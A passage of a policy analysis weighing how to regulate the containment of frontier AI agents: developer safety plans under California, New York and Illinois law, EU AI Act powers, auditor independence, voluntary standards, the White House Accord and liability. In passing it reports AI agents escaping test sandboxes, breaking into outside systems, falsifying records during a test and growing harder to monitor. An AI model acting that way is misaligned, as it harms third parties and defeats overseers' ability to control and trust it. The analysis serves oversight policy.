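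Listing the machines beforehand prevents a developer from claiming after an escape that the invaded machine was part of the test. A developer could respond by listing its whole internal network, so the regulator would need the power to remove machines from the list. The two permitted links are also a risk. An inspector needs the records, but the secrets stolen in July included credentials for OpenAI's monitoring tool.

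Part (c) would have forbidden the credential that many of OpenAI's runs shared. However, it covers only credentials that the developer issues, and agents can also find ones that someone left exposed. A stricter clause would require the developer to remove all other secrets from the listed machines first.

The two-year period in (d) allows for late discoveries, such as the three cases that Anthropic found by reviewing its past tests. A developer could comply and still keep records too disorganized to use, so an inspector should pick one agent and ask to see its full history that same afternoon. The duty to record reasoning will be useful only while models reason in text that people can follow.

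The deadline in (e) runs from the agent's attempt. If it ran from the alarm, a developer whose monitors missed the attempt would have no deadline. The exception for false alarms also needs careful wording. Under (e), a developer who traces an alarm to a known test, as OpenAI's responders did in June, must still stop the test. The time limits will probably become outdated before the rest of the clause, because faster agents can do more in 35 minutes.

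The proof in (f) would probably have caught Anthropic's and Meta's mistakes, since an outside team would quickly have noticed that the machines were online. It might not have caught OpenAI's, because OpenAI's tens of thousands of agents could search for a way out far more widely than a human team could in 100 hours. Repeating the proof after "any change" would also be expensive, because engineers change machines constantly. If the drafters wrote "any major change" instead, developers would call most of their changes minor.

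AISI would have needed the exception in (g) for its own hacking exercise. Approving every request would make the rule ineffective, but if the regulator refused them all, evaluators would know less about what attackers could do. Publishing the number of permits would at least show whether the regulator tended to approve or refuse requests. An exemption for all testing, like the one in the kill switch bill, would defeat the rule's purpose.

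### Ageing rules and box-ticking

Several parts of this clause could be obsolete within a few years, and a developer could satisfy all of them while aiming only to pass inspection. Thierer expects this of AI regulation in general, and warns of a "lowest common denominator" that every company meets and none tries to exceed. He says this would create "a sort of false baseline of safety" instead of competition.

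His argument is strongest for a developer that already does more than the rule requires, because the rule might divert its best engineers to paperwork. It is weaker for developers that do less than the rule requires, as Anthropic and Meta did when they left test machines online. Even a crude rule would have improved their containment if someone had enforced it.

To keep the law from becoming outdated, EFF would write principles into it and leave out the figures. Isolating untrusted programs, limiting their access and watching what they do are old ideas that still apply to AI agents. A principle is also harder to satisfy with paperwork, because an inspector can ask whether the sandbox really isolates anything. But principles make the law less certain. Two inspectors may disagree about the same sandbox, and a developer fined under a vague rule can fairly complain that it could not have known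 what the rule required.

To keep both the principle and the detail, California's report proposes that the state publish a baseline and licensed auditors turn it into tests. AVERI, a non-profit that promotes outside audits of frontier AI, specifically praises this combination in the Governor of California's collection. For the invented clause, the law would contain the duties to isolate, record, detect and stop. The five minutes, the 100 hours and the list of dangerous tasks would go into test procedures, which auditors could revise without waiting for the legislature. Because the baseline would be public, outsiders could see when an auditor's test had fallen below it.

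The kill switch bill handles detail less well. The department's binding rule would be due 90 days after enactment, but its voluntary technical standards for shutdown would not be due until 180 days after enactment. Companies might have to comply for three months before learning what the department considers good practice.

If the detail is moved into auditors' tests, someone must still choose the figures. If that person works for an auditor hired by the developer, the developer may influence how hard its own test is. California's report suggests that the state might assign auditors itself, but leaves that decision to the legislature.

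## The case for safety plans written by developers and checked by outsiders

Under the second position, the developer chooses the figures. It writes a safety plan for its own models and must by law publish and follow it. Suppose OpenAI put its 30-minute rule into the safety plan that California requires. The company would then break the law if its staff let a test run for two hours after an unexplained alarm, even if the agents had done no harm. OpenAI could still drop the rule, but it would have to publish the changed plan and its reasons within 30 days.

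### How a plan becomes binding

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) contains the simplest version of this mechanism. It covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and it puts the heavier duties on those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each of these large developers must write a plan on ten subjects, including how it decides that a model has become dangerous, what it does then, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it manages the risks of models that only its own staff use. The Act leaves the content of the plan to the developer.

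The developer must publish the plan, follow it and review it at least once a year. Before releasing a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. For models in internal use, it sends a summary to the state's emergency services office every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it sets.

Developers must also report "critical safety incidents", normally within 15 days of discovery. Three of the four kinds involve death, injury or an actual catastrophe. The fourth, which requires no harm, covers a model that deceives its developer to undermine controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. California's attorney general could try to apply this to OpenAI, whose agents falsified records during a test meant to measure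 hacking. OpenAI could answer that small, easily spotted falsifications do not show a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

If a large developer departs from its plan, makes a false statement about it or fails to report an incident, the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. The Act has no rule for counting violations. A court might have to decide whether a developer that ignored its plan in 50 test runs broke the law once or 50 times.

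SB 53 does not require an audit. The plan must describe how the developer uses outside assessors, but the law sets no minimum. Employees provide a partial check, because the Act protects staff who work on these risks if they report a violation, and large developers must give them an anonymous channel. They may learn of a breach long before any outsider could. But they will report it only if they recognise it as a breach, and OpenAI's responders in June thought it was right to let the test continue.

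### New York's deadline and Illinois's auditors

Early drafts of New York's RAISE Act required a third-party audit, but the final version omits it, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The maximum penalty was originally $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one, but amendments cut both figures by 90%, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

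The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), closely follows California's but improves on it in a few places. A developer must report an incident within 72 hours of knowing enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred, so it gains little by putting off a formal conclusion. The plan must describe the developer's methods "in detail", a phrase that California's Act lacks. New York is also creating a dedicated office within its Department of Financial Services, funded by the large developers in proportionate shares. The office can write further rules, including on what developers must disclose after an incident.

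New York's shorter deadline of 72 hours will matter less than it appears to, because the state copied California's definition of an incident, which doesn't cover escapes that look harmless.

Illinois added a requirement that each large developer hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on 7 July 2026, four days before the attack on Hugging Face began, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The Senate-passed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives the auditor access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of published documents. The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied", describes any material departures and assesses the company's internal controls. The developer must publish a summary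 and a redacted copy within 30 days.

Two details weaken this check. First, the developer can forbid the auditor to take notes or remove documents and insist on a review at its own offices. This protects real secrets but makes a disputed finding harder to prove. Second, the attorney general, who would bring any lawsuit, is entitled only to the redacted report. If the developer has blacked out the passage describing a breach, the attorney general may not know of any grounds to sue.

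### The European duty behind the plan

The American laws mainly hold developers to their own promises. Whatever a developer has promised, the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks (those large enough to affect the public or the market as a whole). A developer whose plan is too weak can therefore break the Act even if it follows the plan perfectly.

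The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) gives the practical detail, and its Safety and Security chapter deals with these risks. Signing is voluntary, but a company that refuses must show in some other way that it complies. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

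The Code calls for much fuller incident reports than the American laws do. California and New York require little more than a date, a short description and the reason the event qualifies. Signatories of the Code report the chain of events, the model's part in it, the harm and the root cause, as the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) explains. The first report is due within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity. Updates follow every four weeks, and the final report is due within 60 days after the incident is resolved. A regulator that received such a report about the July attack could have learned about the shared credential and the agents' message board, as well as the break-in.

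The European Commission can also examine a model itself. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets it demand access to a model's weights, source code and the machines that run it, and have the developer switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if the evidence points to an infringement. No American state has comparable powers under the three laws above.

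| Law | Developer's main duty | Who checks | Deadline for incident reports | Maximum penalty | Date of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Publish a safety plan and follow it | Attorney general; no compulsory audit | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Publish a detailed safety plan and follow it | New state office and attorney general; no compulsory audit | 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | 1 January 2027 |
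| Illinois, AI Safety Measures Act | Publish a safety plan, follow it and hire an auditor every year | Auditor chosen by the developer; attorney general | 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | 1 January 2027; audits from 1 January 2028 |
| EU, AI Act with its Code of Practice | Assess and reduce systemic risks | The Commission's AI Office, with experts it appoints | 2 to 15 days by severity, under the Code | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties from 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 |

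The maximum European fine, set out in the European Commission's *Article 101*, rises with a developer's annual sales. For a developer with €20 billion in sales, it would be €600 million, several hundred times the American maximum for a single violation. The Commission must show that the developer acted intentionally or negligently. It is unclear whether either maximum is large enough to change a developer's choices.

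### What the AI Office has done with its powers

When agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the European duty to manage systemic risks had applied for almost a year, but the Commission could not impose fines until 2 August, three weeks after the attack.

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, used its new powers quickly. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers and who saw the process from their side. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August. AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reports that more than 30 companies received requests, but the safety inquiry was smaller than that figure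 suggests. According to Mondaq, the questions to those 30 or so companies concerned copyright and training data, while a separate set on security, outside evaluation and monitoring went to developers of some of the most advanced models.

In the autumn, the Commission sent more questions, this time to OpenAI and Anthropic about the escapes themselves. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, disclosed the questions in Lisbon (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). The Commission asked how many incidents had happened, which ones had affected Europe and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that newer models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026).

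Virkkunen said the two companies had filed incident reports as the Act requires. Even so, the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She said this was partly because developers sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. A reporting deadline does not help when the developer has not noticed the incident.

Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites people familiar with the matter who say the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. On 4 December the Commission was still saying publicly that it had only sent requests and was assessing the replies. A case would have to deal with the Act's exemptions for research. Bloomberg's sources suggest the Commission could treat the escapes as failures of risk assessment during internal research, which would set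 an important precedent because so many of the dangerous tests take place before a model is released.

It is too early to say that binding safety plans have failed. When OpenAI's agents escaped, the company had signed the European Code and SB 53 was in force. But no law yet required an outside auditor to look at OpenAI's tests, and the only regulator with large fines could not impose them.

### Anthropic's federal bill and two California bills

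Anthropic has drafted a similar federal bill. Registered evaluators would check developers' models, and developers would have 72 hours to report incidents. A court could issue an order against a developer only for harm above $1 billion in damage or 50 people killed or seriously injured.

The three states use roughly these figures to define a catastrophic risk, while the federal kill switch bill sets its damage threshold at only $100 million. A high threshold is defensible for an order that could interrupt a product on which thousands of businesses rely. But it would also leave the government unable to get a court order in a case like July's, so it would have to rely almost entirely on outside evaluation and reporting. Critics can also object that the bill was written by a company it would regulate, and that company's interest is easiest to see in the threshold.

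Two California bills from 2025 deal with the people who do the checking. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, would have the state license private bodies, now usually called independent verification organisations, to verify AI models. Developers could choose whether to take part. As first introduced, the bill gave them a strong reason to do so, because the developer of a certified model would gain a defence in lawsuits over injury or property damage.

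This reward makes the licence important. A victim could lose a case because a private verifier had approved the model, so a careless verifier would harm people who had no part in choosing it. Verifiers would also compete for developers' business, and a developer that wants the legal defence has reason to choose the most lenient one. The state could revoke a lenient verifier's licence, but officials would first have to find out that it was lenient.

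AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, is more modest. It would require AI auditors to enrol with the state, which would publish a register and accept complaints about misconduct. The register would make it easier to exclude an auditor who has behaved badly, but the bill wouldn't change who hires auditors. Because SB 53 requires no audits, AB 1405 would affect frontier developers mainly if California began requiring audits.

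### Why let developers write the plan?

Developers know their systems better than anyone else, and they change their methods from month to month. Before the July attack, for example, anyone drafting a containment law would have thought of network boundaries and credentials, but hardly anyone outside the company could have known that impossible test questions would help drive agents to break out.

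OpenAI and AISI could respond to such findings within weeks. A developer can add a new safeguard to its plan as soon as its engineers think it works. Legislation is far slower. New York passed the RAISE Act in 2025, but it takes effect in 2027, and Illinois's auditors will start work in 2028. If legislators had fixed a detailed list of safeguards in 2025, developers would now be following a list written before any of the escapes described above.

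Developers also differ from one another. A rule against communication between agents would be vital for a developer that trains agents to work in large groups, but pointless for one that never does. Coglianese and Lazer base their case for management standards partly on such differences.

Virkkunen's remark shows a limit to the argument from knowledge. A developer knows how it built a model, but it knows what its agents are doing only if it watches them, and OpenAI's monitors did not cover the July test. Developers are therefore well placed to decide how to monitor a test, but there is much less reason to let them decide whether to monitor it.

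### Writing an easy plan

Suppose two developers have the same kind of accident, and each takes two hours to stop a test after a serious alarm. The first had promised in its plan to stop within 30 minutes, and the second to "respond promptly and proportionately". Under SB 53 the first developer faces a penalty and the second probably does not, although they behaved identically. This gives the first developer a reason to make next year's plan vaguer.

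Penalizing developers for departing from their plans thus partly penalizes them for writing precise ones. Developers can also weaken a precise promise when it becomes inconvenient. SB 53 requires them to publish a justification within 30 days of a material change, but no official has to approve the change beforehand or accept the justification.

Publishing safety plans puts some pressure on developers, because researchers, journalists and business customers can compare the plans, and a developer that promises much less than its rivals may have to explain why. This works best on companies that care about their reputation for safety. It also requires readers who don't mistake a long plan for a demanding one. All three states allow redactions for trade secrets and security, which may remove the figures needed to compare plans.

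An Illinois audit will not stop developers from writing plans that are easy to meet, since the auditor mainly checks whether the developer has followed its plan. The auditor's assessment of internal controls could expose a weak plan, but Illinois does not penalize developers for having one. New York is better placed because its office could use its rulemaking power to require fuller disclosure, though it could not use that power to dictate how safe developers must be.

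The European approach goes further because the Commission can judge the plan against the Act's own duty to reduce risk. To do that well, it needs to verify what developers tell it. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell complain that the most demanding obligations depend on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing use and test results, and to follow its information requests with evaluations, fines and removal from the market if necessary.

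California's proposed baseline would address the same weakness by setting minimum requirements for every plan. There could be only a few. If they made developers state how quickly they would stop a test, and set an upper limit on that time, the developer that promised to "respond promptly" would have to give a number. Developers could still write the rest of their plans themselves.

### An auditor who wants to be hired again

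Illinois's law contains some sensible protections against biased audits. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. But the developer picks and pays the auditor and can pick another one next year, so the auditor knows it might lose the next contract if its report is harsh.

Nobody has tested how much this matters for AI audits. The best evidence comes from *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), which describes an experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Gujarat required certain polluting plants to have a private auditor measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. As in Illinois, the plant chose and paid the auditor.

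The experiment lasted two years and covered 473 plants. The researchers left about half under the usual system. For the rest, they changed several things at once. They assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent teams remeasured pollution at a random sample of plants, so an auditor who invented a figure might be caught. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings proved accurate.

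Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine solid matter in smoke, but the independent measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors often reported readings just below the limit, which suggests they chose numbers that would let the plant pass. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied.

The plants also cut their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the usual spread in pollution readings, and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. This reduction matters more than the improvement in the reports. The limits had not changed and the researchers had given the plants no new equipment, so the owners apparently decided that polluting had become riskier once the regulator was likely to hear about it.

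The experiment is strong evidence that auditors can be badly biased when the firms they inspect choose and pay them. It does not show which part of the remedy mattered most, because the assigned auditors were also paid by someone other than the firm and risked having their measurements repeated. California's report suggests only that the state might assign auditors. If the developer still paid them and nobody repeated any of their tests, the state would be adopting one part of the Gujarat system and could not expect the same results.

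Paying auditors centrally would be fairly easy. New York and Illinois already plan to charge large developers for the cost of running the states' laws, and a state could add the auditors' fees to that charge. Developers would still pay for the audits, but an auditor would no longer lose money by displeasing a developer.

Repeating the tests would be harder. Particulates in a chimney have a legal limit and an accepted method of measurement, so a second team can show that the first was wrong. But two honest auditors might disagree about whether a developer has "substantially complied" with a plan. Some parts of an AI audit could still be repeated. A second team could take a fresh sample of alarms from a developer's logs and check how long staff took to stop each test, or look for credentials that still work after their expiry date. These checks depend on the plan containing a time limit or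 an expiry date, because even an entirely independent auditor can do little to verify a promise to act "promptly".

AI also has fewer firms to audit, and fewer auditors, than Gujarat had. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, and few outside organisations have the skill to examine them. Assigning auditors at random does less to keep them independent when only three are suitable, particularly if each hopes to do other work for the developers. The European rules take account of this danger. When the Commission appoints an expert to evaluate a model, it chooses the expert itself and considers any contracts the expert has had with any model developer over at least the previous 12 months.

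If applied strictly, that test could exclude many of the people who understand frontier models best, because they often learned about the models by working with developers. The Commission has kept the discretion to weigh such ties rather than automatically disqualify people who have them. A state that assigned auditors would face the same choice, and might have to train some inspectors itself before it could be strict about independence.

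## The case for voluntary standards first

People who favour voluntary standards think engineers do not yet know enough about AI safeguards to settle in law what inspectors should look for. They would let companies and standards bodies try safeguards out and publish what works, and would make the results binding later, if at all. They add that early rules would favour the largest companies and hold back whichever country adopted them. The Trump administration mostly takes this view, which also has some support abroad. The declaration from the February 2026 AI summit in New Delhi stresses "industry-led voluntary measures", according to MeriTalk, whereas the first summit's declaration, in 2023, concentrated on safety and fair access.

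### What engineers still do not know

Monitoring AI systems after release is the clearest example of immature engineering. NIST (2026) held three workshops and reviewed the research on how organisations do it. Its report lists gaps, barriers and open questions, along with repeated calls for guidance on basic methods. A legislator drafting a monitoring requirement in spring 2026 would have struggled to define good monitoring.

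Dean Ball, a former White House official who contributed to the administration's AI strategy, makes a similar point about guardrails in *What Should Be Done*, a June 2026 essay in Hyperdimensional. He argues that people learn what works from real use, and compares this to cybersecurity, an industry nobody could have designed when software was new. Anthropic released its Fable model with very strict guardrails in some areas, and Ball thinks that watching millions of people use it would have shown the company where it could safely loosen them. This is a good argument about guardrails on a public product, but it is less reassuring about containment, where the lessons come from escapes that harm outsiders such as Hugging Face.

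Europe shows what can happen when the law comes before the standards. In a 2024 study for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, Pouget and Zuhdi found that AI standards lagged behind those of comparable industries. The EU adopted its AI Act that year anyway, before the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC had written the standards for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. The two bodies missed their first deadline, in April 2025. The first draft they released for public consultation, that October, covered how a company manages quality, not how well a safeguard performs. In November the Commission proposed delaying the corresponding legal duties because the standards were not ready, and the EU adopted a delay in July 2026.

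Supporters of voluntary standards can fairly treat this as a warning. But the Commission requested those standards because of the Act, so they might have taken much longer if legislators had waited for them before passing it.

### NIST's work on AI agents

The American alternative is to have NIST develop standards with industry and let companies choose whether to adopt them. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* describes a programme that its AI centre launched for this in February 2026. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) lists the programme's three parts: industry-led standards, open-source protocols that let agents work together, and research on agents' security and identity. Much of this is meant to encourage the use of agents, and only some of it is relevant to containment.

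The most relevant results so far are two pieces of guidance from October. The incident practices that NIST published with the NSA and CISA on 16 October go beyond isolation and shutdown. According to National Law Review, they include planting "canaries", tripwires that catch an agent outside its limits, and having developers attack their own monitors to find weaknesses. If an incident happens during training, the developer should also take care that its repairs do not teach the model to hide better. Later phases may add more guidance on training and testing agents, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

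A security company's co-founder complains in TechRadar that the practices do not include monitoring the accounts and access tokens an agent uses to reach other companies' systems. Those companies' logs matter because the agent does not write them.

Eleven days later, NIST published ten principles on agent identity, under which every agent has its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it. Its access is temporary and revocable, and it cannot alter the record of its actions. NIST had received more than 600 responses to an earlier paper on the subject. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, NIST acknowledges that today's standards and technology do not fully meet every principle, and it plans demonstrations followed by a detailed practice guide.

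If Congress had copied the first document into a statute on 17 October, the law would have lacked something that NIST covered before the end of the month. For monitoring, this is a strong argument against writing current practice into law. But it does not justify delaying every requirement. Engineers knew long before 2026 that thousands of test runs should not share a credential, and what NIST learns about agents is unlikely to change that.

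### The charge of regulatory capture

On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that Congress consider mandatory risk assessments, independent audits and evaluators based inside the companies. Developers would also wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, replied that the plan was "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry bends regulation to its own advantage (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). He argued that large developers can absorb the fixed costs, but that the plan cannot work for the many small custom models that businesses are now building.

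Requiring all companies to buy the same audit gives larger ones an advantage, even if they do nothing better. If the audit costs $2 million (an invented figure), it takes 0.4% of annual revenue from a company that earns $500 million and 20% from one that earns $10 million.

However, the $10 million company would fall far below the revenue thresholds for SB 53's heavier duties and for the federal kill switch bill. Sacks's objection is stronger against rules based on an agent's permissions, which would apply even to small companies that only use agents. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about small models, especially ones that people can download and strip of their guardrails. Exempting small companies saves them money but leaves some of those models uncovered.

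Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), an opinion column, notes that the Civil Aeronautics Board regulated American airlines for 40 years and never approved a new major carrier. The Board decided who could enter the market, so its record is a reasonable warning about schemes in which officials approve each model before release. A rule about how to isolate a dangerous test gives officials far less opportunity to keep competitors out.

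The column also quotes Sacks's complaint that METR, the non-profit that investigated OpenAI's agents, is "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". If that is a good reason to distrust compulsory audits, it is an equally good reason to distrust voluntary ones, where the company usually picks the auditor.

### Falling behind China

According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 described a race for "global dominance", mainly against China, and treated a hands-off policy as the way to win it. Sacks still argues along these lines, saying in Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'* that China is unlikely to stop its own AI work and "they will race ahead" if American companies pause all development.

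How much this matters depends on what a rule would delay. A 60-to-90-day wait between models would slow a developer, and a Chinese competitor would not have to wait. Closing a sandbox's connection to the internet would take some engineering time and make certain tests less realistic, but the developer could keep training. An escape also causes delays. OpenAI had to shut down its test in July and then spend weeks investigating.

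### The White House Accord

The fullest version of the voluntary approach is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement that President Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign.

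The Accord has four layers of control. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the dates that the White House and the companies set for them on 3 December.

| Layer | What the company is to do | Date set on 3 December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor its models during training and deployment, and keep them from hacking | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
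| Internal team | Check that the controls, monitoring and detection work, and fix problems | Form it by 31 December 2026 |
| Outside auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| Independent board committee | Oversee the other layers and receive their reports | "Aim to" meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance |

Under the accord's short passage on containment, companies are to ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). They are also to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment (how far a model behaves as its developer intends), particularly around cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats.

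This resembles a performance standard. It fits the July attack better than the kill switch bill does, because it has no exception for testing. But the Accord does not mention sandboxes, credentials or shutdown, and it includes no pass-or-fail test. It also has no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. A company could therefore have its auditor check the controls against the company's own minimum standards. The signatories have agreed to meet regularly to develop shared standards, which might eventually fill this gap.

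Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's analysis, warns that those meetings could raise antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow development. An agreement on how to isolate a test is easier to defend than one on how fast to build models, but the same executives are discussing both. A legal requirement would remove the need for such agreements.

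In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official of the US committee that reviews foreign investments objects to the pact's wording. The companies "believe" that each of them "should" adopt the four layers, and the former official argues that government lawyers would strike out both words because nobody could prove a breach of them. This criticism is slightly unfair, since the signatories also state that they are committed to the controls. The December dates also make the pact easier to check, because on New Year's Day anyone will be able to ask each company whether it has hired an auditor.

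The Accord may also bring in auditors sooner than the states will. If all six companies keep their word, each will have an outside auditor about a year before Illinois's audit requirement takes effect. But the auditor will report to the company's own board, and the public may learn little of what it finds.

### When a promise becomes expensive

Nobody can fine a company for breaking the Accord. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that President Trump called it "morally binding" and wants the companies to police themselves. In The Tribune's *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action*, Sacks argues that the market will provide the enforcement because customers already punish unpredictable models. After the Hugging Face attack, he says, it is therefore good business for developers to give up some power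 for reliability.

There is some evidence that AI companies will delay or withhold models even when no statute requires it. OpenAI announced in September that it would not release its GPT-6.1 Astra model because of safety concerns, as Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked* reports. Anthropic postponed releases and put off the first stage of training its next model by six weeks, VandeHei and Allen write.

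Both decisions came during intense public attention, and it is hard to know what the companies would have done without it. The pressure to break a promise also varies. A developer earns back much of a model's cost in the few months before competitors catch up, according to Hyperdimensional, so every week of delay is expensive. If a developer found a hole in its sandbox two weeks before a release, with a competitor about to launch a similar model, rebuilding the sandbox would be most expensive just then. A voluntary promise would give the developer no assurance that its competitor would do the same. Amodei concludes that only a law can make everyone comply. Microsoft's AI chief, whose company did not sign the Accord, also told Axios that there is no way forward without regulation.

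Customers are also poorly placed to punish companies for harming third parties. The Australian government was harmed as a third party when OpenAI's agents breached one of its systems, and OpenAI took 84 days to notify it, according to TechRadar. Google took about four months to confirm a breach by one of its Gemini models in May. Customers could not react to either incident until they heard about it.

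### Requirements that nobody wrote down

Events in June 2026 contradicted the voluntary approach's assumption that companies without a binding standard are free to proceed. President Trump had signed an executive order for the voluntary testing of frontier models, and Ball had predicted that this would work as a compulsory licence. The administration then had Fable withdrawn from public use over security fears, and OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of American companies at the government's request.

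Neither developer could find out what approval required. Ball, who notes in his essay that he is not speaking for OpenAI, thinks the officials did not know either. An official who has no standard to apply takes a risk by approving a model and almost none by refusing, so Ball expected the answer to be "no" every time. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* contains a similar criticism of the order. The order's tests are classified, and it creates a "trusted partner" status without criteria for who qualifies.

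This weakens the argument from competition in particular. Keeping a finished model off the market probably cost the developers far more than a published rule on sandboxes would have, and they could not plan for it. Ball compares the developers to cryptocurrency companies, which came to prefer clear regulation after the Biden administration used its powers against them unpredictably.

Ball expected any standard that officials published that June to be out of date by September, and he doubted that they had the expertise to write a good one, so he does not conclude that they should have rushed one out. The staff of NIST's AI centre might have supplied that expertise, but they had reportedly been under an order to stop work for much of the crisis.

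## The case for liability for harm in place of compliance rules

Under liability, officials would not need to write a standard. A developer that expected to pay for every break-in by its agents would have a reason to keep spending on containment as long as each extra dollar prevented more than a dollar of damage.

Under negligence, an injurer pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, it pays for the harm its activity causes, however careful it was. Under product liability, a manufacturer pays for harm from a defective product, whether the defect lies in its manufacture, design or warnings. If an agent escaped from an excellent sandbox and caused damage, the developer would probably owe nothing under negligence but would owe the full amount of the damage under strict liability.

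### Shavell's comparison

Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, names four factors that determine whether liability or regulation controls a risk better: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay for the harm, whether the injurer might escape being sued, and what each system costs to run.

Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, puts the first three into mathematics. A firm spends an amount *x* on care. An accident happens with probability *p(x)*, which falls as the firm spends more, and does harm *h*. Society is best off when the firm chooses the *x* that minimises the cost of care plus the expected harm:

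*x + p(x) × h*

Under liability alone, the firm faces a smaller bill. It pays only if someone sues, which happens with probability *q*, and it cannot pay more than its assets, *y*. It therefore minimises:

*x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)*

Suppose that isolating a test costs $3 million and cuts the chance of a damaging escape from 10% to 2% (all the figures are invented). If an escape would do $100 million of damage, isolation prevents $8 million of expected harm and is well worth its cost. But if only one escape in four leads to a suit, isolation saves the developer just $2 million in expected damages, so the developer leaves the test connected. A developer certain to be sued but with only $30 million to pay damages would make the same choice, because isolation would save it $2.4 million.

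A safety rule avoids both problems, since the developer has to isolate the test whatever its assets or its chances in court. But the regulator does not know how much harm each firm could do, so in Shavell's model it sets one standard for all firms, based on the average risk. A developer whose agents could do only $20 million of damage would then spend $3 million to prevent $1.6 million of expected harm, while one whose agents could do $1 billion of damage might need far stronger safeguards than the rule required. Regulation therefore works better than liability when firms pose similar risks, have few assets or rarely face suits, and liability works better otherwise.

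### An escaping agent under the four factors

Developers know their own tests better than a regulator does, which favours liability. But a developer that underestimates a danger will also underestimate what it might have to pay. Shavell extends the model to a regulator that knows something about the risk that firms do not, in which case a standard can correct their mistake. OpenAI's responders saw no need to stop the test in June. A government that received incident reports from every developer might have recognised the danger sooner.

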